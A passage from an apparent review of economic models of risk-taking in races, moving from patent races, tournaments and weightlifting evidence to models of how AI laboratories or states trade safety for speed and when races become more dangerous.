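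Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is too far ahead, so a dominant player emerges quickly. The same equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a dominant firm earns 10 a year, a firm far behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 3 each because they undercut each other's prices. A patient firm in a tie can expect about 5 a year in the long run, more than the 3 it earns while level, so both firms want to break the tie. If level firms earned 6 each, both would play safe. In a close race, a leader's caution therefore depends partly on how much firms earn when they are level.

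Earlier work on patents found the same difference between leaders and followers. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, published in *Management Science* in 1987, models two firms that must complete two stages of innovation. The follower is more likely than the leader to choose a riskier path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. The leader invests more than the follower, and both compete harder in the later stage.

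### Gambling or giving up

A trailing competitor can also leave the race. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, adds this possibility, and lets the risky option have a better or worse average than the safe one. (A Hail Mary pass is a long, desperate throw in American football.)

In Liu's model, two competitors each pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the race. Safe work moves a competitor forward at a steady rate, while risky work moves it forward or back at random around some average. Only the current leader can succeed, and if it does, it takes the whole prize. Its hazard rate, the chance of success per unit of time given that success has not yet come, is constant.

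The trailing competitor drops out if it is too far behind. Until then it always takes the risky option, no matter how poor the average return. If both sides worked steadily, the gap would never change, and the trailing competitor would bear the running cost with no chance of catching up. A lower average return from the risky option makes it quit sooner, but does not make it switch to working steadily. A larger prize or a lower running cost keeps it in the race for longer. If the risky option had no variance, it would quit as soon as it fell even slightly behind.

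In Liu's model, rivals that are well behind and have no gamble to take have already dropped out, so a leader that sees a rival still spending money from that far back should suspect that it is gambling.

The leader's own behaviour depends on the average return of the risky option:

- If it is no better than safe work on average, the leader never gambles while ahead.
- If it is much better, both competitors always choose it, simply because it is a good investment.
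- If it is slightly better, the leader works safely when the gap is small but gambles when the rival is close to quitting, in the hope of pushing it out.

Liu's formula gives the size of the average advantage the risky option needs. Suppose the leader's hazard rate is 0.2 a year, the discount rate is 5% a year and the prize is worth ten years of running costs. Safe work produces one unit of progress a year, and progress from a year of risky work has a standard deviation of one unit. The leader then takes the risky option throughout if it averages at least 1.17 units a year, and only near the rival's quitting point if it averages between 1 and 1.17. A leader can therefore gamble from far in front, which does not happen in the simpler models, but only if the rival might quit and the risky option is better on average.

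Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, gives a different reason why trailing firms take long shots. In his model, a standard method of research becomes more expensive the further a firm falls behind, because the firm has to catch up on the leader's knowledge before it can add to it. A "crazy" method is less likely to succeed for the same effort, but it costs the same from any position. Once the gap is large enough, the trailing firm switches to the crazy method because the standard one has become too expensive, not because it values variance in itself.

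Andrews's example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected the next temperature record to come from organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller worked at an IBM laboratory in Zurich that others considered a backwater for this research. They were not experts in organic compounds and tried oxides called perovskites instead. Their material superconducted at 30 kelvins, far above the previous record.

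In this model, a leader has less reason to hurry. Once the rival has switched to the crazy method, its effort no longer depends on the size of the gap, so the leader cannot discourage it by moving further ahead. Andrews finds that cheaper long shots reduce both firms' effort even while the race is close, because falling behind does less harm and a big lead is worth less.

### When risk changes how hard both sides work

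In the models so far, risk changes who wins. It can also change how hard the competitors work, and in that case a leader may want more risk. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, calls the change in the chance of winning the likelihood effect and the change in effort the effort effect. In the models he discusses, contestants first choose how much risk to take and then how much effort to put in.

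Hvide (2002), whose results Kräkel summarises, considered identical contestants. Each wins half the time whatever the risk, so the likelihood effect disappears. Taking more risk makes the result depend more on luck, which makes effort less worthwhile, so both choose as much risk as they can and then hardly work. Kräkel describes this as implicit collusion, because two workers who could not agree to be lazy can still make their results so random that neither has a reason to work hard.

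Kräkel and Sliwka (2004) gave one contestant a head start. As usual, the likelihood effect favors low risk for the leader and high risk for the trailing contestant. The effort effect depends on the size of the lead, because more luck reduces effort in a close contest and raises it in a lopsided one. Both contestants therefore save effort by choosing high risk when the lead is small and low risk when it is large.

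The effort effect can be strong enough to make a leader gamble. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 100, and each can choose luck with a standard deviation of 3 (low risk) or 4 (high risk). An effort of e costs 0.75e². If the leader has a head start of 1 point and both choose low risk, the leader wins 59% of the time and spends 28 on effort. If both choose high risk, it wins 57% of the time and spends 16. Both contestants choose high risk, which lowers the leader's chance of winning by two percentage points but saves it 12 in effort.

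With a head start of 10 points, the leader plays safe because both effects now favour low risk. For the trailing contestant, the two effects conflict. Gambling against a safe leader raises its chance of winning from 0.9% to 2.3%, which adds 1.4 to its expected prize money but only about 0.3 to its effort cost, so it gambles. Both contestants would play safe only if the trailing contestant's added effort cost exceeded its gain in expected prize money.

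In Kräkel's own model, the contestants differ in how much they want to win, rather than one having a head start. The one who wants it more works harder and becomes the favourite. Because the gap comes from the contestants' efforts, changing the risk also changes the gap, and Kräkel shows that the underdog may even prefer low risk because its chance of winning is then higher. If contestants can choose unlimited risk, however, the underdog always does at least as well by taking enough risk to give each side an even chance of winning.

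All of this assumes that each side responds to the other's choice of risk. If a laboratory keeps its choice of project secret, its rival cannot ease off in response, so only the effect on the chance of winning remains. The usual pattern of a cautious leader and a gambling rival therefore seems more likely in secretive races than in open ones.

### Gambling among equals

Competitors may gamble even when they are not behind. When many compete for one prize, even a competitor with average prospects must expect somebody else to do better than average. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model and a laboratory experiment. Each contestant can choose any distribution of performance, as long as no result is below zero and the average is the same for everyone.

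Suppose that average is 10 and the winner takes everything. In the model's equilibrium, two contestants each choose a distribution of results spread evenly between 0 and 20, with a standard deviation of 5.8. With ten contestants, each chooses a distribution that extends from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20.6 and half of the results below 0.2. The highest of the ten results is 53 on average, although each contestant's own average is 10.

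In the experiment, subjects built their distributions on a screen, so Fang and colleagues could see the whole gamble as well as its result. Adding contestants without adding prizes led subjects to choose wider and more lopsided distributions, with a longer tail of high scores, as the model predicted. Weighting the prizes more steeply toward the top had the same two effects. The model also predicted that enlarging a contest while keeping the same share of winners would widen the distributions, but it did not.

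The experiment shows that people respond to prizes for coming first by choosing options with a wider spread of outcomes, even when nobody is behind. A leader with many rivals should expect some of them to gamble whatever their position. The experiment does not show how a leader and a trailing competitor differ, because the subjects all had the same average.

Fang and colleagues also explain that earlier models often predicted all-or-nothing behaviour because they usually allowed only symmetric distributions. In the model by Gaba and colleagues (2004), where all winners get equal prizes, contestants take as much risk as possible if fewer than half will win, and none if more than half will. When contestants can choose lopsided distributions, they take gradually more risk as competition increases.

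### Who gambles most

Evidence on how a competitor's position affects risk-taking comes mainly from finance and sport. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997) studied mutual funds, whose managers compete for investors' money through annual rankings. Funds that were trailing at mid-year made their returns more volatile afterwards. In football, Grund and Gürtler (2005) found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution.

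The fund studies infer risk from returns, which can become more volatile even when a manager hasn't chosen to take more risk. Weightlifting avoids this problem because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 attempts at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has three attempts in each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt in each lift counts toward the final score. Announcing a heavier weight is a bigger gamble because it adds more to the score if the attempt succeeds but makes failure more likely.

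Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different stages of the same competition, which removes the effect of lasting differences in strength between higher- and lower-ranked athletes. Announced weights rose from first place to sixth and then declined. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. From seventeenth place down, announced weights no longer differed significantly from the leader's.

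Lifters behind the leader take only modestly more risk. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the 1.8 kg lowers the sixth-placed athlete's chance by roughly two percentage points.

An athlete was also at least ten percentage points more likely to lift the same announced weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure at the top. This could also explain why trailing athletes announce heavier weights, since an athlete who is more likely to lift a given weight can sensibly ask for more. But it does not explain why announcements stop rising after sixth place while the chance of success keeps improving. Nor does it explain why the differences in announced weight between neighbouring places were largest between first and second (0.4 kg) and between third and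 fourth (0.2 kg), where moving up one place means gold or a medal.

Athletes' choices depended on their distance from rivals as well as their rank. Those close behind the competitor above them and well ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more than athletes with close rivals on both sides. Those far behind the competitor above and only just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less. Both differences fit athletes weighing what they could gain against what they could lose.

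Contestants can misjudge their position. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (2025) cites evidence of overconfidence among chief executives, finance chiefs and fund managers, all of whom often compete on relative performance. Weightlifters can read the rankings on a public board, but a laboratory that wrongly believes it is ahead may play safe when gambling would give it a better chance of winning.

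The decline after sixth place differs from the result for normal distributions, in which a competitor will give up more average performance for extra spread the further behind it is. The results differ because a lifter can only choose from a limited range of gambles. Nobody can add 50 kg to an attempt, just as the bold step of +2 in the one-round example is useless to a competitor 3 units behind. When the available gambles are small, they are most useful to competitors just behind the leaders, and those far behind have little reason to take any.

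Research may offer larger gambles. In Andrews's model, one success with the crazy method takes a firm past the leader from any distance, and the firms far behind are the ones that try it. To guess which rivals are gambling, a leader therefore needs to know how far a single success could move them. If successes bring small gains, it should watch the competitors close behind, but if one discovery could put even a distant laboratory in front, the most likely gamblers may be laboratories that the leader no longer counts as rivals.

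## How much safety a leader will trade for speed

A laboratory can gain time by shortening tests, skipping reviews or deploying a system before its staff understand it, but each shortcut may raise the chance of a disaster. The fourth premise is that when an uncertain rival makes speed more valuable, the leader has good reason to accept more of this risk. Whether that is true depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, how safe the rival's victory would be, and how much risk each gain in speed adds.

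### The most risk worth taking

The derivation below takes a general inequality from a 2018 online essay, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, and assumes that luck is normally distributed. It does not come from a published model.

Let a safe victory be worth 1 to the leader and a disaster 0. The rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the leader's enmity. At e = 0 the leader doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Let q be the chance that the rival's victory, if it comes, is safe. The leader starts from full safety and can extend its lead from d to d + x by accepting a probability r(x) of causing a disaster if it wins. Its expected payoff is

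Φ((d + x)/σ) × (1 − r(x)) + [1 − Φ((d + x)/σ)] × (1 − e)q.

A little more speed turns some defeats into victories, at a rate equal to the marginal value of speed, φ(d/σ)/σ. Each of these is worth 1 − (1 − e)q more to the leader than the defeat it replaces. But the shortcut also adds danger to all the victories that the leader would have had anyway, which come with probability Φ(d/σ). The trade is worthwhile if the disaster risk added per unit of lead is below

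acceptable risk = [1 − (1 − e)q] × φ(d/σ)/(σΦ(d/σ)).

With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 10, the formula gives these values.

| Combined spread σ | Chance of an upset | Marginal value of speed (points per unit) | Acceptable risk (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 30.9% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 40.1% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The premise holds for the first step down the table, where a rival with a spread of 10 justifies more than twice as much risk per unit of lead as one with a spread of 5. It fails after that because acceptable risk peaks when the combined spread is about 1.2 times the gap and the chance of an upset is 20%. As the spread widens further, acceptable risk falls even though the rival becomes more likely to win.

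The amount of safety a leader will trade for speed peaks a little later than the value of speed does, and then falls more gently, because the formula divides by the leader's chance of winning. The leader's carelessness causes a disaster only if the leader wins, so a leader that often loses gives up less by being careless.

With full enmity, the leader maximises its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its victory is safe. At a spread of 10, one more unit of speed raises its chance of winning by 2.9% of the current level, so the leader will accept a relative fall of up to 2.9% in the chance that its victory is safe.

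The same multiplication works for larger bargains. Suppose the leader could gain 5 units of lead by accepting a 10% risk of disaster, or 2 points per unit. Its chance of a safe victory would then change as follows:

- from 97.7% to 89.9% at a spread of 5
- from 84.1% to 84.0% at a spread of 10
- from 69.1% to 69.6% at a spread of 20
- from 59.9% to 58.2% at a spread of 40.

The leader should accept this trade of safety for speed only at a spread of 20, where it gains half a percentage point. At a spread of 10 it should refuse. The formula's rate of 2.9 points of safety per unit of speed holds only for very small gains in speed, so it doesn't justify the trade.

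### Cheap and expensive precautions

Acceptable risk is the most disaster risk the leader should accept for a unit of speed. The technology determines how much risk that speed actually adds. The leader should refuse a unit of speed that adds 5 points of disaster risk and take one that adds half a point, whichever of the four rivals in the table it faces. The rival's spread changes the decision only when the added risk is somewhere between those values.

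Precautions often have diminishing returns, as when the first safety test finds the worst faults and the twentieth finds very little. The last precautions then add almost no safety, so a leader with any enmity should give up a few of them even against a weak rival.

Suppose that giving up x units of precaution adds x units to the lead and creates a disaster risk of x²/400. The first unit adds 0.25 percentage points of risk, the tenth adds 4.75, and giving up 20 units makes a disaster certain. With full enmity and a gap of 10, the leader's best choices are as follows.

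| Combined spread σ | Precaution given up (units) | Disaster risk if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.9% |
| 40 | 3.0 | 2.2% |

The rise and fall remain, and a leader facing the third rival should accept about ten times as much danger as one facing the first. An uncertain rival can therefore be a reason to reduce a safety margin, but it is a poor reason to eliminate it, since the leader in this example never gives up more than a fifth of its precautions.

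### Enmity and reckless rivals

Full enmity is an extreme assumption, and it strongly affects the acceptable risk. The table shows this risk, in percentage points per unit of lead, when the gap and the combined spread are both 10.

| Enmity e | Rival's victory certainly safe | 80% safe | 50% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A leader with no enmity and a careful rival should give up no safety for speed, however likely it is to lose. If the rival is reckless, even a friendly leader has some reason to hurry. At full enmity, the rival's recklessness makes no difference, because the leader gets nothing from the rival's victory whether or not a disaster follows.

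Enmity (e) is measured relative to the cost of a disaster, so even bitter enemies can have a low e. Roussel and colleagues let the cost of a disaster exceed the value of winning, which they set at 1. If a safe defeat is worth 0 and a disaster costs 4, rescaling the payoffs gives an enmity of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The leader should then accept only 0.6 points of risk per unit against a careful rival in the same position. If a disaster cost 1, enmity would be 0.5 and the acceptable risk would be 1.4 points.

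An agreement between firms can also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If every firm starts with full enmity, pledges half of its prize and considers the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625.

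In the formula, q should be the chance that the rival's narrowest victories are safe, because a small gain in speed prevents only those. This chance may differ from the average over all the rival's victories. Once the leader has accepted a disaster risk r, its own victory is worth only 1 − r, so the first factor shrinks to 1 − r − (1 − e)q. With e = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the leader has nothing to gain from winning once its own risk reaches 55%.

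The 2018 essay considers a player with no enmity facing a reckless rival. The player can match the rival's chance of winning only by being equally reckless, and its chance of winning and its safety both change linearly as it moves toward the rival's level of recklessness. The player should start copying the rival only if its present chance of winning is below 25%. (The essay first gave a different condition, and the author accepted a reader's correction.) This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival makes winning more valuable but makes imitation more dangerous in the same proportion. A leader with a better than even chance of winning should therefore not begin to copy the rival.

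All of this assumes that the leader's shortcuts do harm only if the leader wins. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, so a disaster can strike before anyone has won. The leader's shortcuts then also make it less likely that the rival wins safely. With full enmity, acceptable risk stays the same, because the leader puts no value on a safe victory by the rival. With an enmity of 0.5, a careful rival and a spread of 40, it falls from 0.8 to 0.6 points per unit.

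### Teams from the same pool

So far the rival's precautions have been fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a standard model in which every team chooses its own precautions while n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and scores c − s. The highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are the ones used above, with the same enmity between every pair of teams.

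Each team's capability is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution gains a team one unit whatever the value of µ, so when µ is high, capability rather than corner-cutting decides most races. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know.

**No team knows any capability, even its own.** All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cost is ε/n, the extra danger multiplied by the chance of winning. The two balance at

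s = µ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1.

The balance from the derivation applies here too. The marginal value of speed is 1/µ, and each unit of speed always reduces safety by 100 percentage points. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of a disaster is 25%.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x now chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, which is x/2 in the example. Capable teams are more careful because they will probably win and their carelessness would probably matter. The most capable team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

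**Every team knows every capability.** Now the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. The second team could win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. That would be worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of exactly

s = Δ/e, or full safety if this exceeds 1.

At that level the second team would have to take so much risk to win that it prefers to lose. With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of a disaster is 51.9%.

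The next table varies µ, keeping two teams and full enmity.

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls down every column as µ rises. Armstrong and colleagues explain that cutting corners brings less advantage when capability matters more. Raising µ also widens the spread of both teams' capability. It raises their averages too, but equally, which changes nothing because only differences affect who wins. In this model, then, more uncertainty makes the race safer, contrary to the argument for hurrying against a dark horse.

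The mechanism depends on what the teams know. Without information, a wider spread makes a tie less likely, so a little extra speed is less likely to change who wins. With public information, the teams aren't uncertain about each other when they choose, and a larger µ helps because it tends to put more distance between them.

### Too much information

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With full enmity and a µ above 1, public information is more dangerous than private. This is because only weak teams take risks when information is private, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ. When information is public, a strong leader takes risks whenever another strong team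 is close behind, and the probability of that shrinks only like 1/µ.

The safety ranking of the three information conditions depends on enmity, e. If e is 0.5 instead of 1 in the example with µ = 1.5, the chance of a disaster falls to 0% with no information, 33% with private information and 30% with public information. Public information is now slightly safer than private because a moderately hostile rival stops trying to catch up at a smaller gap than a fully hostile one.

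More teams usually increase the danger. With µ = 1.5 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk without information from 25% to 70%, and it reaches 75% in the other two cases. The exception is private information when µ is large. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more firms add to the danger, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. In their model, firms in a large enough market keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them.

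*Racing to the Precipice* makes the questionable assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes the payoffs of such a race as having a cliff. A team just below its rival's score can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Because the gain has a fixed size, a small enough loss of safety is always worth it to the team. Uncertainty about the rival's capability smooths the cliff, which helps explain why ignorance looks so safe in the model. Luck in the research itself should smooth it too.

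### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that luck. They keep two competitors, the uniform distribution of capabilities and the choice of safety, but replace the cliff with a logistic contest. A state with performance k₁ = c₁ − s₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a lottery, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the one with the cliff.

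When neither state knows any capability, their formula for the equilibrium gives these risks for µ = 1.5 and full enmity.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| No limit (no luck) | 25% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 3.7 or less | 0% |

Luck makes the race safer because it makes cutting corners less useful. Allan Dafoe calls the marginal value of speed "competitive pressure", and it is zero when luck alone decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, with no information or private information, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that a race with no luck is riskier than one decided by luck alone. In their simulations, as decisiveness increases, risk climbs steeply at first and then declines slightly after decisiveness passes about 20.

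The effect of luck is clearest in the public case, because the cliff reduces safety most when two states are equally capable. Without luck and with full enmity, such states drop every precaution. With luck, the equations for the logistic contest imply a safety level of 2/m for each state, where m is decisiveness. That is 20% at a decisiveness of 10, 40% at 5 and full safety at 2. Luck raises safety less for a state with a lead of 0.3, from 30% without luck to 35% at a decisiveness of 10 and 53% at 5.

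Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is also why luck can change whether public or private information is riskier. States that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and race to the bottom. As luck grows, close rivals that can see each other restore their precautions quickly, while states that cannot see their rivals respond more slowly. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they find that public information is riskier above a decisiveness of about 6 and private information is riskier below it.

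That reversal should be treated with caution. Their formula for private information calculates a state's chance of winning from the gap in capabilities, as if both states took equal precautions. But in the same equilibrium the more capable state takes more precautions, and so loses part of its advantage. This doesn't matter without luck, because the more capable state still wins, but it matters in a logistic contest. Solving the contest numerically at a decisiveness of 5, with their values for µ and enmity, gives a disaster risk of about 31% with private information and 39% with public. Private information is therefore still clearly safer in this case, although they report the opposite. The case for openness looks stronger when enmity is moderate, as in the example without luck.

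In both models only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally and enmity is full, the risk at a decisiveness of 5 in the table rises from 8% to 54%, because each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions but gives up just as much speed for them. This increase can easily outweigh the reduction in risk that comes from luck.

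### When only the rival's spread grows

In both models, all competitors draw their capabilities from the same distribution, and in the logistic contest luck affects them equally. Nobody is ahead before the draw, and changing µ or m cannot make one competitor less predictable than another. The finding that spread makes races safer therefore comes from contests between equals. The derivation looks quite different when one competitor is less predictable than the others.

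| Combined spread σ | Acceptable risk, level competitors (points per unit) | Acceptable risk, leader ahead by 10 (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

For level competitors, each doubling of the spread halves the acceptable risk. A leader has much less reason to take risks when the spread is small. Its willingness to take them rises as the spread grows, then falls again. At very wide spreads, its lead hardly matters and it behaves almost like a level competitor.

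Suppose now that only the rival becomes less predictable, and that the two results are independent. If the leader's own standard deviation is 5, its acceptable risk is 1.1 points per unit when the rival's result is certain, rises to 2.9 when the rival's standard deviation is 10, and falls to 1.6 when it is 40. If the leader's own standard deviation is 15, the combined spread is already past the point where acceptable risk peaks. Acceptable risk then falls from 2.8 points when the rival's result is certain to 2.2 when the rival's standard deviation is 20, so a leader whose own research is erratic has no reason to cut its safety margin when a rival's research becomes erratic too.

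The model by Roussel and colleagues does have a fixed gap between a frontrunner and a laggard, and the same rise and fall is hidden in it. Each state either pauses, with no risk of disaster, or races, with a 15% risk if it wins. They conclude that certainty encourages racing and that moderate uncertainty makes room for a pause. For a frontrunner, that is only half right. Take a gap of 0.2, a rival that is racing and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Their formula gives the lowest cost of disaster, as a multiple of the value of winning, at which the frontrunner prefers to pause:

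- 0.95 when technological uncertainty is 0.05
- 1.35 when it is 0.1
- 0.70 when it is 0.2
- zero when it is 0.4, so that the frontrunner pauses whatever a disaster would cost.

Raising the uncertainty about the rival's prospects from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the frontrunner more willing to race, because a rival that was nearly beaten now has a real chance of winning. Uncertainty favours a pause only when it rises above 0.1.

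The derivation also limits how much risk an uncertain rival can justify. With full enmity, the acceptable risk per unit gained peaks at 0.29 divided by the gap. Suppose that each unit gained adds the same amount of risk, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, and that dropping every precaution would gain the leader 10 units and make a disaster certain. Each unit then adds 10 percentage points of risk, so the leader should keep every precaution against any rival more than 2.9 units behind, however widely the rival's prospects are spread. With an enmity of 0.5 and a careful rival, a gap of 1.5 units is enough.

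In *Racing to the Precipice*, when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are public, a leader whose lead is half of what it could gain by dropping every precaution still causes a disaster half the time. Luck plays no part in who wins, but the leader takes that risk because the second team would otherwise overtake it by dropping its own precautions.

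## When the trailing competitor cuts corners

When Bednorz and Müller tried perovskites, failure would have wasted some of IBM's laboratory time without harming its rivals. A trailing competitor can also gamble by deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand, and a failure may then harm everyone.

This difference also matters to the trailing competitor. In the one-round example, it could ignore the bad outcome of its bold step. Suppose instead that the step wins 40% of the time and causes a disaster the other 60%. On the scale used for the leader, playing safe means certain defeat, worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, while the gamble is worth 0.4. The trailing competitor therefore takes the dangerous deployment only if its enmity is above 0.6, but it would take a research bet with the same odds at any enmity above zero. At full enmity, it considers a disaster no worse than defeat, so it values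 the two gambles equally.

### Waiting or deploying

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that race to be first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the laggard may catch up with or overtake the leader. At every stage, a state can wait and learn more or deploy what it has. A more capable version gives it a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that knows more can get the same performance with less risk.

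Researchers find that a trailing competitor cuts corners when it is very hostile and not far behind in capability. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. A trailing competitor that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not cut corners unless it catches up.

A simplified version of the choice shows why. Suppose a competitor that deploys now wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability δ, and otherwise its rival wins safely. If it waits, it wins safely with probability v, and otherwise the rival does. When w is larger than v, deploying now is the better choice if

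e > δ/(w − v + δ).

The figures below are invented, but they reproduce the pattern.

| Position | Wins if it waits | Wins if it deploys now | Causes a disaster if it deploys now | Deploys if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0.91 |
| Close behind | 5% | 35% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Level | 50% | 55% | 2% | 0.29 |

At an enmity of 0.6, a competitor far behind waits, because deploying would be ten times as likely to end in disaster as in victory. A competitor close behind deploys, because it has a real chance of winning now and little chance later. If it drew level, it would still deploy, but better knowledge would cut the risk of a disaster from 20% to 2%. At an enmity of 0.35, only a competitor that has drawn level deploys, so catching up makes the race more dangerous.

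When knowledge grows by chance, one lucky discovery can move a competitor from hopelessly far behind to close behind the leader, where it is most dangerous.

### When safer technology brings more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risks because each one has become less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that if competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

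If the competitor close behind in the table had an enmity of 0.3, it would deploy only if the chance of a disaster were below 12.9%. At 20% it waits, so it causes no disasters. If safety research lowers the chance to 12%, it deploys, and the risk rises from zero to 12%. Further research would then reduce the risk, but not to zero, where it was when everybody thought the technology too dangerous to use.

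With an enmity of 0.6, the same competitor already deploys at a 20% risk, so the same research lowers the risk to 12%. Partial safety improvements are therefore most likely to backfire when competitors are friendly enough to have been holding back from deploying.

According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a low risk of disaster can sustain a perpetual race in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, while a high risk rules one out.

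### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

Roussel and colleagues ask which combinations of racing and pausing are stable, meaning that they are equilibria. They describe four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, it is stable for both to pause and also for both to race, so each state will pause only if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

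The combination in which the leader races and the laggard pauses is not on the list because it is never stable at the levels of uncertainty considered.

They compare technological uncertainty of 0.1 with 0.2. For a capability gap of 0.2 and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give the outcomes below. The cost of a disaster is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning, and the percentages are the chance of a disaster.

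| Cost of a disaster | Uncertainty 0.1 | Uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race (15%) | Both race (15%) |
| 1 | Both race (15%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (6.6%) |
| 2 | Leader pauses, laggard races (5.7%) | Both pause (0%) |
| 4 | Both pause (0%) | Both pause (0%) |

More uncertainty makes both states more willing to pause, because cutting corners improves their odds of winning by less. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by 4.5 when uncertainty is 0.1, but only by 2.1 when it is 0.2. At a disaster cost of 1, raising uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 leads only the leader to pause, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. Even so, the chance of a disaster falls by more than half, because the cautious leader still wins 56% of the time.

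When the states are level, neither has more reason than the other to pause, so Trust replaces Subversion. With uncertainty of 0.1, level states need to trust each other if the harm from a disaster is between 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning. With uncertainty of 0.2, that range is 0.8 to 2.2, and above it both states pause whether or not they trust each other.

A hopeless laggard is treated differently in this model than in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a laggard that will almost certainly lose risks very little by racing. When uncertainty is 0.1 and the rival pauses, a state level with its rival will also pause once a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but a state very far behind will keep racing until that ratio reaches 4.2. Such a laggard still poses little threat, since with a gap of 0.5 it would win about 3% of the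 time by racing and cause a disaster 0.4% of the time.

The right treatment depends on when the danger arises. If a failed attempt can do as much harm as a successful one, a competitor that races from far behind is dangerous even though it will not win.

### A race between people

These models assume that a trailing competitor calculates its chances correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave.

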